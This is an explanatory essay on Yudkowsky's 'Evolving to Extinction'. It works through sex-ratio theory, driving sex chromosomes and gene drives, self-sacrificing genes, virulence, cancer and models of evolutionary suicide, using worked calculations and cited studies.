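# Yudkowsky's "Evolving to Extinction" and the blindness of natural selection

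## What the essay argues and why sex ratios come first

*Evolving to Extinction* is a short essay on evolutionary theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection does not work for the good of a species. Selection can make a gene more common in a population whether or not the gene helps the species, so a species can die out as a result of its own evolution.

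The essay appeared on 16 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about, in the words of the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page, "the systemic mistakes humans make". GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative front end to the later site LessWrong, lists thirty of Yudkowsky's posts for that month, many of them on evolution. He regarded evolution as a practice case, reasoning in a related post quoted on LessWrong's *Evolution* page that people who cannot see clearly what follows from one simple criterion of success have little hope with anything more complicated. In the later book edition, the essay is the fifth of twelve chapters in *The Simple Math of Evolution*.

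### Gene frequencies and the size of the population

An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene at the same place on a chromosome. A population of 1,000 animals, each with two copies of a gene, has 2,000 copies in all. If 500 of those are one particular allele, that allele has a gene frequency of 25%. An allele reaches fixation when it has replaced all its alternatives. Fitness here means how many copies an allele, or the animal carrying it, leaves in the next generation relative to its rivals.

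An allele's relative frequency can rise even as the population shrinks. Suppose that some generations later only 200 of these animals are left, carrying 400 copies of the gene, and that 300 of those are our allele. Its frequency has tripled, from 25% to 75%, but the population has lost four fifths of its members, and there are fewer copies of even this allele than before. The frequency doesn't reflect these losses because it is only the allele's share of the copies, which can rise to 100% in a population of any size.

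Yudkowsky does not claim that selection usually harms species. An allele for sharper eyesight may well benefit the species, but it spreads because sharp-eyed animals leave more young. An allele that helped the species but left its carriers with fewer young than their neighbors would ordinarily become rarer.

### "For the good of the species"

Before the mid-1960s, serious biologists often explained animal behavior by its benefit to the group. In a 1962 book, the Scottish biologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animal populations evolve to avoid overexploiting their resources. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that he knew less prudent animals might take advantage of prudent ones in the same group, and that he looked for the answer in group selection, in which some groups survive or spread better than others. The American biologist George Williams attacked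 this way of thinking in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). According to Asher's *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (2025), group selection was unpopular after Williams's book for much of the late twentieth century, though resistance to it has since softened.

Yudkowsky had covered the dispute nine days earlier in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, using the example of foxes and rabbits. If some foxes hold back from breeding, the rabbits they spare also feed unrestrained foxes, which raise more cubs as a result. Restraint can spread only if its benefits go disproportionately to animals that also carry the tendency to restraint. Yudkowsky writes this condition as C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is the fitness lost by the animal that holds back, B is the fitness its neighbors gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbor. If an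 animal gives up one unit of fitness and its neighbors gain four, the sacrifice can spread only if relatedness exceeds a quarter.

Group selection can sustain altruism, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. In one simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, entirely altruistic groups do twice as well as entirely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace one in five animals that die. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the group size doubles to 50, or the fitness loss doubles to 6%, selfishness takes over the whole population.

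Having fewer offspring at a time isn't always a sacrifice, because a parent that lays four large eggs instead of eight small ones may end up with more surviving young. In the comments under the same post, Yudkowsky reports that Williams showed that observed cases of apparent restraint closely match what is best for the individual parent.

### Two groups on either side of a mountain

The story of foxes that breed too freely is vivid but open to dispute. Yudkowsky's first example in the new essay is something anyone can observe: most animal species produce about as many males as females. This ought to look odd to anyone who thinks evolution serves the species, because one male can father the young of many females, and in most species he does little to raise them. Most of the males are therefore surplus to the group's needs.

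Yudkowsky quantifies the waste with an example of two groups on opposite sides of a mountain. Each mother in group A bears 2 sons and 2 daughters, while each mother in group B bears 1 son and 3 daughters. He says that B will have 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren, but doesn't show the calculation. If every female finds a mate and we count each child once, under its mother, the size of a generation depends only on how many daughters the previous one contained.

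| Descendants per founding mother | Group A | Group B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 | 4 | none |
| Grandchildren | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 50% |
| Great-grandchildren | 4 × 4 = 16 | 9 × 4 = 36 | 125% |

Group A doubles each generation and group B triples. After another generation, group A has 32 members and group B has 108. If selection between groups were the stronger force, species should look like group B.

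### Why the rarer sex is worth more

Yudkowsky explains why they do not with a standard argument that biologists usually credit to Ronald Fisher's 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. Every child has exactly one father and one mother, so the males of a generation must have exactly as many children in total as the females. In Fisher's words, "each sex must supply half the ancestry of all future generations".

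When males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female, because every child has one father and one mother. A mother with an inherited tendency to bear sons therefore has more grandchildren than other mothers, and the tendency spreads. As males become more common, the advantage of bearing sons shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. The same reasoning applies in reverse when females are scarce. The British biologist William Hamilton set out the argument in this form in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967) and added that polygamy makes no difference to it.

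In group B, each daughter has 4 children, and each son has 12 on average because there are three females for every male. An ordinary mother therefore has 12 grandchildren through her three daughters and 12 through her one son, or 24 in all. (This is twice the 12 in the table because each grandchild now counts for both of its grandmothers.) A mother from group A, with 2 sons and 2 daughters, would have 24 + 8 = 32 grandchildren in group B, a third more than her neighbors. A mother of four sons would have 48, twice as many as an ordinary mother. Any heritable leaning toward sons will therefore spread through group B and turn it, over generations, into group A. The group's growth slows from tripling each generation to doubling, even though no mother does worse at any step by following the trend.

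A compact formula covers all such cases. Burd (2024), in *Why the Shaw–Mohler equation works and when it doesn't*, traces it to a 1953 paper by Shaw and Mohler. A parent's genetic contribution to its grandchildren's generation is proportional to

m/M + f/F,

where m and f are the parent's own sons and daughters, and M and F are the numbers an average parent has. If x is the share of sons among one parent's young and X is the share in the population, with family size the same for everyone, this becomes x/X + (1 − x)/(1 − X). Raising x pays whenever 1/X is greater than 1/(1 − X), which is to say whenever males are fewer than half. At X = ½ every mixture of sons and daughters gives the same return, and no parent can gain by changing.

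The formula also qualifies a figure in the essay. Yudkowsky imagines a population in which everyone bears 1 male per 10 females, and says that a mother who bears only males makes "a genetic killing", since each son will leave ten times as many descendants as a female cousin. Tenfold is right for comparing one son with one daughter, but too high for comparing the mothers, because an ordinary mother also has a son. If each mother has eleven offspring, the mother of sons scores 11/1 + 0 = 11 and an ordinary mother scores 1/1 + 10/10 = 2, so her advantage is 5.5-fold, which is still very large.

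### Equal investment, not equal numbers

Yudkowsky is careful to say that selection leads to equal total parental investment in sons and daughters, which need not mean equal numbers of each. Suppose a son takes half the resources to bear and raise that a daughter does. If the two sexes were equally common, a son would produce as many grandchildren as a daughter for half the investment, so mothers who shifted toward sons would have more grandchildren. This advantage disappears when there are two sons for every daughter, because each son then has, on average, half as many children as each daughter for half the investment.

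The idea is older than Fisher. Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, finds a first version in Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) and a nearly modern one in a 1914 paper by John Austin Cobb, a solicitor with no academic post. Cobb used it to explain why slightly more boys than girls are born. More boys died in childhood, so parents put fewer resources into the average boy. Darwin had difficulty with his version partly because he too began asking what would be good for the species, and he withdrew it in a later edition, writing that it was "safer to leave its solution for the future".

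The result depends on assumptions that the essay leaves out. Equal investment follows only if a little extra investment brings a similar proportional return for either sex. Gardner points out that if extra food greatly improves a daughter's fertility but barely improves a son's mating prospects, parents do better to invest more in daughters. Hamilton raised a more damaging problem. Fisher's argument requires males to compete for mates across the whole population, which Hamilton thought "actually unusual". If brothers compete mainly with one another for the same few females, an extra son mostly takes matings from his brothers, so his mother gains little by having him.

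Yudkowsky concludes too quickly, from a glance at the statistics of a maternity ward, that individual selection overwhelmingly outweighs group selection in humans. He does note that the comparison depends on the resources needed to raise boys and girls in a hunter-gatherer society, which someone would have to estimate. But half of a man's sperm ordinarily carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so human births would be roughly even by default, with or without Fisher's pressure to keep them there. An even ratio in one species is therefore weak evidence about the relative strength of individual and group selection. The study of sex allocation across many species provides better support, and Gardner counts it among the best quantitative evidence for Darwinian adaptation.

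### A loss, but not an extinction

The example shows that selection can remove something that would have been better for the group. Yudkowsky imagines a deity creating a species with the ideal sex ratio for surviving disasters and adapting to new conditions. Selection among individuals would soon shift that ratio to equal investment, and the benefit to the species would do nothing to prevent it. Asher notes that one could call even this process a kind of group selection, since the group's make-up determines how each mother fares, but allows that much of the difference is in wording.

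Whether faster growth is better for the group depends on its circumstances. It helps a population that is recovering from a crash or settling empty land, but in a full habitat it leads to the overexploitation that Wynne-Edwards thought animals had evolved to avoid. Two people who both believed in evolution for the good of the species could therefore disagree about whether group B was better off.

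Nothing in the example dies out. Group A still doubles every generation; it grows more slowly than it could but is otherwise healthy. The process is also self-limiting, because the advantage of bearing sons disappears as sons become common. A species can evolve to extinction only if something keeps spreading even as the population fails. Yudkowsky's remaining cases are a gene for sacrificing oneself to save the species, viruses that multiply too fast for their hosts to pass them on, segregation distorters (which get into more than the usual half of a parent's sperm or eggs), stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, a perfect DNA-copying mechanism, bystanders who each wait for someone else to help, and cancer.

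## Genes that spread by cheating at inheritance

A segregation distorter gets into more than the usual half of a parent's sperm or eggs, so it can keep spreading even in a declining population. It is one kind of selfish genetic element, a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission even when this harms the organism carrying it. Yudkowsky's example is a driving Y chromosome in mice, which makes its carriers father only sons. He is right about what such a chromosome would do, but the mice he describes do not seem to exist.

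### A Y chromosome that leaves only sons

Suppose that a mutant Y chromosome disables all the sperm with an X, but that its carriers have as many young as other males. All of a carrier's young are then sons with the mutant Y, while an ordinary male has half as many sons. If p is the share of males that carry the mutant, and mating is random, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 + p).

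The odds, p/(1 − p), therefore double every generation. Only ordinary fathers have daughters, so the female share of births is (1 − p)/2.

The table starts with one carrier in 1,000 males. The last column assumes that there are 1,000 females at the start and that each female has exactly two surviving young, so the population would otherwise stay the same size.

| Generation | Males carrying the driving Y | Females among the young they and other males father | Expected number of females alive |
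|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 970 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 24.7% | 412 |
| 12 | 80.4% | 9.8% | 67 |
| 14 | 94.3% | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 1.5% | 0.1 |

Hamilton made the same assumptions in his 1967 paper and also found that the expected number of females falls below one in the 15th generation. He admitted that two young per female was a severe assumption. If each female could raise eight, the number of females would begin to fall only when three quarters of males carried the driving Y, which happens by generation 12. But the extra young only delay extinction, because the share of ordinary males, the only source of daughters, keeps falling by nearly half each generation.

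When females are scarce, a daughter gives a parent more grandchildren on average than a son does, and this normally brings the sex ratio back to even. A Y chromosome gains nothing from daughters because it never passes to them. The shortage also doesn't reduce the driving Y's advantage over an ordinary Y, since males carrying either one have equal trouble finding mates.

The geneticist Terrence Lyttle tested the idea in 1977 with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. He used males whose Y chromosome was joined to a segregation distorter from another chromosome, so that they fathered only sons. In cages with normal flies, these males became more common, much as a simple model predicts. Eventually there were too few females and the population died out, generally within about seven generations. Lyttle estimated the males' fitness at two to four times that of ordinary males; the calculation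 above uses two.

### A driving X can enlarge a population

The Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson had warned of a similar danger in 1928, according to Ågren and Clark's *Selfish genetic elements* (2018). He found a driving X chromosome in the fly *Drosophila obscura* and noted that the resulting excess of females could drive a population extinct. In Hamilton's model, a driving X spreads about a third as fast as a driving Y, because an X chromosome spends only about a third of its generations in males, where the distortion takes place.

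A driving X makes the population grow at first because it shifts births toward daughters, as in Yudkowsky's group B. More daughters mean more young as long as there are enough males to fertilize them. In Hamilton's model, the population collapses only when males become too scarce.

A weaker driving X need not cause a collapse. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, reran Hamilton's model with different strengths of drive, keeping his assumptions that each mated female has two young and each male can fertilize two females. The population died out if more than 75% of a carrier's working sperm had the X, and grew indefinitely if between 50% and 75% did. Suppose every X in the population is a driving X. At 75%, four young consist of three females and one male. He fertilizes two of the females, who have four young between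 them, so the population stays the same size. At 60%, every female finds a mate and the population grows by a fifth each generation.

The model has no limit on food or space, so the growth is only potential. Meng and Yamashita also studied *Stellate*, a real X-linked distorter in flies, and put its average strength at 73%. This is very close to the threshold, but a population can withstand a stronger drive if males can fertilize more than two females, as male fruit flies can.

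### The mouse in the essay

Yudkowsky writes that some mice have a segregation distorter on "the male sex chromosome" that causes only sons to be born. The well-known distorter in mice is the t-haplotype, which is on chromosome 17, not a sex chromosome. Arora and Dumont (2022), in *Meiotic Drive in House Mice*, report that males with one copy pass it to more than 90% of their young, while females with one copy pass it to half. Both sons and daughters inherit it, so it does not produce all-male litters.

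According to the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics' *Targeted inheritance of sex improves animal breeding* (2025), the t-haplotype produces substances that spread to all the developing sperm and impair their swimming. It also produces an antidote that stays in the sperm carrying the t-haplotype, so those sperm swim better than the others and are more likely to fertilize an egg.

What holds the t-haplotype back is partly the harm done by two copies. Many versions kill embryos that inherit two, and males that survive with two different versions are sterile. Suppose that two copies always kill, that one copy does no harm, and that a male carrier passes the t-haplotype to a share m of his young. It then stops spreading when the share of adult mice with one copy is

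1 − √(1/m − 1).

When m = 0.9, the t-haplotype stops spreading once two thirds of adults carry it. At that point, a fifth of embryos die. Real carriers have other disadvantages too, including smaller litters. Arora and Dumont estimate that the t-haplotype has nevertheless persisted for more than half a million years.

The mouse studies cited here describe no natural Y chromosome that produces all-male litters. The closest case they describe is a conflict between two families of genes, *Slx* and *Slxl1* on the X chromosome and *Sly* on the Y. When researchers reduced the activity of the X-linked genes, litters contained more males, and when they increased it, litters contained more females. Fertility fell in both cases. The X-linked and Y-linked genes are normally in balance, but *Reenacting a mouse genetic evolutionary arms race in yeast* (Arlt, Kruger and colleagues, 2025) describes their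 rapid evolution as an arms race.

Biologists have now built something closer to Yudkowsky's mouse. Bauer, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Female- or male-biased offspring generated by targeted distortion of sex chromosome transmission*, put the t-haplotype's antidote gene on the Y chromosome. When the fathers also had the sperm-impairing genes on chromosome 17, 105 of 122 offspring (86%) were male. But the antidote harms sperm when those genes are absent, so the same Y chromosome then led to 65% daughters, and one with an improved version of the antidote gene led to 88%. Putting the improved gene on the X chromosome led to 78% sons.

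Bauer and colleagues intend the method for livestock, where farmers often want only one sex. Without the sperm-impairing genes, the method has the advantage that young of the desired sex do not inherit the inserted gene. Even the male-biased version would be unlikely to sweep through wild mice, because a son that inherited the altered Y without the genes on chromosome 17 would father mostly daughters.

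### Why distorters rarely finish the job

The most common explanation is that the rest of the genome evolves suppressors, which are genes that weaken or disable a segregation distorter. When a driving Y has made females scarce, a suppressor that lets males father daughters again spreads because those daughters have more young than the average male. Hamilton pointed out that suppression would slow the driving Y without stopping it. The driving Y could eventually spread to every male, but the species would still have a normal sex ratio.

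A cross between two populations can expose such a hidden distorter, because some offspring inherit it without its suppressor. Hamilton thought this might explain why crosses between strains of the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* sometimes led to all-male families. Arora and Dumont suspect something similar in a set of laboratory mouse lines bred from eight founding strains. More than a third of the lines have skewed sex ratios, though the founding strains do not. Nobody has yet identified the genes responsible.

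In later cage experiments, reported in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .2*, Lyttle (1979) followed populations that had no major suppressors at the start. They evolved resistance through many genes of small effect, and new mutations supplied much of the variation they needed. This kind of suppression takes time to evolve, so it works best against a weak distorter or in a population that is declining slowly.

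One population escaped in another way. In fruit flies, an animal with two X chromosomes is female even if it also has a Y. Lyttle (1981) explains in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3* that XXY females sometimes lay eggs containing both of their X chromosomes. If a sperm with the driving Y fertilizes such an egg, it produces another XXY female. Only about 4% of their eggs had both X chromosomes, but these eggs became the main source of females once the driving Y was common. Lyttle's simulations predicted that the population would settle at about 60% males, almost regardless of the strength of the drive. Mice could not escape this way because an XXY mouse is male.

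Suppressors cannot be the whole explanation, since some distorters persist at intermediate frequencies without any known suppressor. Fisher, White and colleagues (2025), in *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency*, studied one such distorter, a driving X chromosome in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They exposed flies to different doses of a pesticide and counted the survivors and their offspring. Males with the driving X and females with two copies died more often than other flies of their sex, with or without the pesticide. Females with two copies also had the fewest offspring, while females with one copy had the most. In such a population, the driving X gains from its effect on sperm and from the greater number of offspring of females with one copy, but it loses more as females with two copies become common.

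Distorters face a further disadvantage when females mate with several males. A male whose distorter disables half his sperm has fewer left to compete with those of other males, so he may father fewer young than his rivals. Fisher and colleagues say that this can keep a distorter from reaching fixation in such species. Sperm competition cannot explain why distorters remain at intermediate frequencies in some species whose females mate only once.

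A species can also survive because its population is divided. Hamilton reasoned that if animals mated mainly with their neighbors, a driving Y would wipe out the local population, and normal animals from nearby would then move into the empty space. Yudkowsky likewise mentions speculation that group selection keeps the mouse distorter rare. He adds that if mice could fly and migrated for the winter, they would probably form a single breeding population and evolve to extinction.

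A reader objected in the comments that the local extinction of mouse groups is itself group selection. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the essay, which says only that group selection is usually weak. Conditions here are unusually favorable to it because affected groups disappear instead of just growing more slowly. But this doesn't protect the species if carriers from each affected group start more than one new outbreak before the group disappears, because the distorter will then keep spreading.

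The flying mice are a weaker argument. In one large population, a t-haplotype that kills mice with two copies would settle at a stable frequency instead of replacing the normal version. Arora and Dumont also report that the t-haplotype is rarer in larger populations, where sperm compete more and selection removes harmful genes more efficiently. The prediction would hold for a true driving Y chromosome if it didn't seriously reduce its carriers' fitness and no suppressor arose in time.

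Such an extinction counts as evolution under the usual definition, though another reader doubted that it should. Evolution is usually defined as a change in gene frequencies, and the driving Y replaces the ordinary Y before the last animals die.

Few driving Y chromosomes are known today, and it is hard to tell why. They may seldom arise, or suppressors may hide them, but Hamilton suggested that a species prone to them would die out before anyone could study it. Fisher and colleagues say that extinctions caused by distorters are inherently hard to verify in the wild.

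### Engineered drives in mosquitoes

Researchers are trying to build distorters that wipe out populations of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The usual design is a gene drive that cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all of the carrier's offspring inherit the drive. If the drive disrupts a gene that females need to be fertile, females with two copies of the drive are sterile, and the population shrinks as the drive spreads.

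Early versions failed because some mosquitoes had mutations at the target that prevented cutting but left the gene working. The 2025 review *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes* describes one drive that reached a frequency of 97% before resistant alleles displaced it. A later drive targeted a part of the *doublesex* gene where almost any mutation is harmful. Ashley Yeager's *Study: Gene Drive Wipes Out Lab Mosquitoes* reports that a caged population produced no females after eight generations and collapsed. Imperial College London's *Malarial mosquitoes suppressed in experiments that mimic natural environments* reports that no resistance to the drive arose in larger cages meant to resemble natural conditions.

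*Engineering resilient gene drives for sustainable malaria control* (2026) tested the *doublesex* drive in cages seeded with resistant alleles. One of these alleles gave only partial resistance, because the drive could still sometimes cut it. The drive spread anyway, but did not eliminate the population. A distorter can therefore become common without causing extinction, even when its designers chose the target for that purpose.

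Other teams aim for an excess of males. Grilli, Vertsimakha and colleagues (2026), in *Sex distorter male drive for resistance-resilient population control*, note that enzymes that destroy the X chromosome in developing sperm had already caused caged mosquito populations to collapse. Putting such an enzyme on the Y chromosome would create the driving Y that Hamilton imagined, but cells switch off the sex chromosomes at the stage when the enzyme has to act. Grilli and colleagues instead built a gene drive that sits on another chromosome and also destroys the X. Among the young of males carrying the drive, 91% were sons and 87% inherited it. The few daughters that inherited it were sterile, which gives resistance less opportunity to spread.

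Grilli and colleagues have simulated releasing the drive but have not tested it in population cages. In the simulations, the drive kept fertile females at or below half their original number for about 75 generations, compared with fewer than 25 and fewer than 10 for two older designs. The population eventually recovered in all three cases as resistance evolved.

A similar attempt in mice has been less successful. Bunting and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the potential of X chromosome shredding for mouse genetic biocontrol*, found no significant excess of males in any of their lines. The most promising line had 152 sons and 122 daughters, a difference that could be due to chance.

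### DNA that copies itself around the genome

Transposons are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in the genome. Yudkowsky says that they make up about 50% of the maize genome, but the maize genome sequence published in 2009 put the figure at nearly 85%. He also mentions P elements, which spread through wild populations of *D. melanogaster* within about 50 years. Ågren and Clark say that P elements probably came from a related species, and that laboratory strains lack them because researchers collected those flies before the invasion. When males with P elements mate with females without them, their young are less fit. In the reverse cross, the young are normal, because mothers with P elements pass on small RNA molecules that silence the elements. Species can survive with so many transposons partly because of such defenses, and partly because the most harmful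 insertions tend to disappear along with the animals or plants that carry them. Yudkowsky says that transposons do not help a species but may not extinguish it. Some insertions have proved useful, and Ågren and Clark cite adaptive changes in fruit flies and dogs.

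## Extinction without cheating genes

A segregation distorter breaks the rules of inheritance, but genes that obey the rules can also endanger a species. Sometimes the adaptation itself destroys a viable population, as a driving Y chromosome would. The review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) describes this kind of extinction, though biologists usually explain extinctions by an outside change. In other cases, the population does well until something outside it changes, and it then dies out because evolution has left it unable to respond.

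Unlike Yudkowsky's viruses and cancers, his self-sacrificing gene, bystanders and perfect copying mechanism all need an outside threat to drive the species extinct.

### The Frodo gene

Yudkowsky's "Frodo gene", named after Tolkien's hobbit, makes its carrier die to save the species. Suppose each of 1,000 animals has one copy of the gene's site, 100 of them carry the Frodo gene, and one carrier dies to avert a disaster. Afterward 99 of 999 animals carry the gene, so its frequency has fallen from 10% to 9.91%. If the population returns to 1,000 after each averted disaster, the gene disappears after about 105 of them, and the next disaster kills every animal.

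The gene declines even though its benefit is enormous, because carriers and non-carriers benefit equally. When the whole species benefits, the average beneficiary is no more likely to carry the gene than any other animal. The relatedness F<sub>ST</sub> is then zero, so no benefit is large enough to satisfy the condition C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>.

Dividing the species into groups helps only a little. In the simulation that Yudkowsky cites in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, halving the benefit to the group makes selfishness universal or nearly so. When altruism reduces an animal's fitness by more than 10%, it can survive only in groups of about five. A Frodo gene far exceeds that threshold, because it takes away all of a young carrier's fitness.

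But the decline can be very slow. In a population of 1,000, chance differences in reproduction typically shift the frequency of such a gene by about one percentage point per generation, ten times the loss from one sacrifice. So the gene could become common by luck, though selection would still slightly favor any mutant that lacked it. If every carrier died in the first disaster, the gene would vanish at once.

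### Waiting for someone else to help

The bystander effect is the tendency of people to help less often when others are present. Yudkowsky says that a student who seemed to be having a seizure got help 85% of the time from a single bystander and 31% of the time from five. The figures come from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, but Yudkowsky misreads the 31%. Each session had only one real participant, who heard the other voices on a recording, so 31% is how often that one person helped when he or she believed four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the victim would get help 84% of the time (1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup>), about as often as from one person alone.

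Yudkowsky speculates that hunter-gatherers evolved to delay in the hope that somebody else would take the risk. Game theorists study this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Every bystander gains b if anyone helps, but each helper pays a cost c. With n bystanders, the stable outcome is for each to help with probability

1 − (c/b)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>.

If helping sets a bystander back by a tenth of the benefit, each bystander helps with a probability of 90% in a group of two and 44% in a group of five. The chance that at least one helps falls only from 99% in the group of two to 94% in the group of five. So competition to hold back doesn't have to end with nobody helping.

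The evidence from real emergencies is even more encouraging. A 2019 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. Intervention was more likely when more people were present. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that genes for delay spread in the way he suggests, and he extends the idea to threats facing all of humanity by analogy. People in the street can see the victim and act alone, which is seldom possible when the danger is to the whole species.

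### A perfect copying mechanism

Yudkowsky next imagines a set of genes that copies DNA without error. Most mutations that affect an animal harm it, so animals with perfect copying have healthier descendants. They produce no helpful mutations of their own, but their offspring can inherit helpful mutations from the other parent. Perfect copying therefore spreads until no animal mutates at all. When an ice age comes ten thousand years later, the species cannot adapt.

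The argument depends on sexual reproduction, because in a species that reproduces by cloning, a helpful mutation stays in the lineage where it arose. A lineage with perfect copying would eventually lose to one that still mutated. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, six of the twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates. The genes that caused the extra mutations spread because they stayed together with the few mutations that helped.

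Ten thousand years is probably too soon for the disaster. A species without new mutations still has the genetic differences it started with, and these disappear slowly. If only chance removes variation, a population with N breeding animals keeps about e<sup>−t/2N</sup> of it after t generations. With 10,000 breeding animals, 61% would be left when the ice age began if a generation took one year, and 98% if it took 25 years. Selection would use up variation in some traits faster, but the species would need much longer than ten thousand years to run out.

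Better copying could even protect a species at first. Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, sequenced the genomes of beetles from experimental populations. Populations with stronger competition for mates carried fewer harmful mutations, and having more of these mutations predicted a higher risk of extinction. Selection among individuals therefore made extinction less likely in this case.

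Real mutation rates stay above zero for at least two reasons. Accurate copying takes time and energy, so beyond some point, greater accuracy does more harm than good. Selection also becomes too weak to improve accuracy further, which the geneticist Michael Lynch calls the drift barrier. Sex separates an unlinked gene for better copying from the healthier DNA it has produced after about two generations on average. If each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1%, a gene that prevents one such mutation per 1,000 offspring gains an advantage of about 2 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 part in 50,000. In a population of 10,000, chance outweighs any advantage below about 1 part in 20,000. This barrier stops the last small improvements, but it wouldn't stop Yudkowsky's imaginary mechanism, because a leap to perfect accuracy would give a much larger advantage.

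It is hard to observe whether new or existing variation saves a species from a sudden change. When a population survives only because it adapts, biologists call it evolutionary rescue. A January 2025 review, *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, explains that direct evidence from nature is scarce because researchers need many comparable populations, many generations and control over the environment. In *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, a model published in October 2026, rescue was more likely from an infectious disease than from a permanent stress on every individual, because the animals that escaped infection kept the population going. An ice age would be closer to the permanent stress.

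Selection also does not prepare a population for bad times as well as it could. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) simulated populations in randomly changing environments. The strategy with the fastest average growth did not have the lowest risk of extinction, and the evolving populations did not converge on any of the fixed strategies that best balanced growth against that risk.

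### Viruses and cancer

A virus that copies itself quickly can infect more new hosts per day, but it may also kill its host sooner. Suppose that an infected host never recovers, that it dies of other causes at a rate of μ = 0.01 per day, and that the virus adds a death rate of α. If the virus spreads at a rate of 0.27α/(K + α) per day, with K = 0.04, the average number of new infections from one host is

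R<sub>0</sub> = 0.27α / [(K + α)(μ + α)].

| Extra death rate per day (α) | New infections per host |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 |

The number is highest when α = √(Kμ), which is 0.02 here. When α exceeds about 0.22, the number falls below one and the virus dies out. The myxoma virus that Australians released in 1950 to control rabbits killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years somewhat less lethal strains had largely replaced the original, because a rabbit that lived longer could infect more others.

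The calculation assumes one strain per host. When two strains share a host, the faster one leaves more copies, and the slower one gains little by sparing a host that its rival will kill anyway. Yudkowsky treats the viruses in each host as a group, and describes a conflict between selection within groups and selection among them. The same conflict can arise between species. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* models two parasites that infect the same hosts, and finds that they can evolve greater and greater virulence until one dies out. The survivor's virulence then returns to √(Kμ).

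Yudkowsky didn't know of any disease that biologists had observed evolving to extinction, but thought that it had probably happened many times. *A mathematical framework of consumer-resource dynamics* (2025) shows that it can happen in a model. When a virus evolved much faster than its host, the host's average fitness fell too low for it to survive, and both died out. Real viruses often recover before this happens, because fewer hosts carry two strains as infections become rarer, and milder strains then regain their advantage.

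Cancer is selection among the cells of one body. A mutant cell that divides when it should not leaves more descendants than its neighbors, and its descendants compete in turn. An animal normally keeps this under control partly because all its cells descend from one fertilized egg and are almost genetically identical, so a cell that helps the body by not dividing also helps copies of its own genes. Mutations make the cells less alike, which weakens this effect. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a tumor in which some cells ferment sugar and release lactic acid. The tumor grows at first, but once these cells make up about 10% of it, the acid kills cells faster than they divide.

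A real tumor more often kills the body and dies with it, but a few cancers have survived by spreading to new hosts. One passes between dogs during mating and has outlived the dog in which it arose by thousands of years. Another passes between Tasmanian devils when they bite one another, and it has greatly reduced their numbers. These cancers face the same trade-off as a virus, because they also need a living host to reach the next one.

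### When adaptation destroys a population

Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain that evolutionary suicide can happen when an evolving trait changes how a population grows until its only stable size is zero. They describe a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams in which a fixed number of predators, each able to eat only so much, hunt an evolving prey. If the predators take 100 animals a year, each animal's risk of being eaten is 10% in a population of 1,000 but 20% in a population of 500. Greater risk favors animals that hide more and feed less. These animals have fewer young, so the population shrinks and the risk to each remaining animal rises again.

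Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, showed that for a wide class of models the collapse has to be sudden. If a population dwindled smoothly toward zero, its last members would live in an almost empty habitat, where animals with the older, less harmful trait could multiply and those with the harmful trait could not. Selection would then reverse. Suicide is possible if the population is still dense when it crosses the threshold for collapse, because selection still favors the harmful trait. This can happen, for example, in a species whose members can find mates only when the population is above a minimum size.

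Boldin and Kisdi (2016) found an exception in diseases that spread equally well however few hosts remain, as some sexually transmitted infections may. The host population can then decline gradually, because the harmful strain keeps its advantage even when hosts are scarce. A driving Y chromosome likewise keeps its advantage over an ordinary Y.

A population can evolve to extinction without selfish competition. Earlier models had produced evolutionary suicide only when a trait's success depended on how common other traits were. In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) built models in which selection steadily increases a single measure of fitness and the population still dies out. But these models do not show that such extinctions are common. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, Parvinen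 and Brännström (2016) modeled animals choosing where to settle and found that evolution generally made populations more stable and only occasionally destroyed them.

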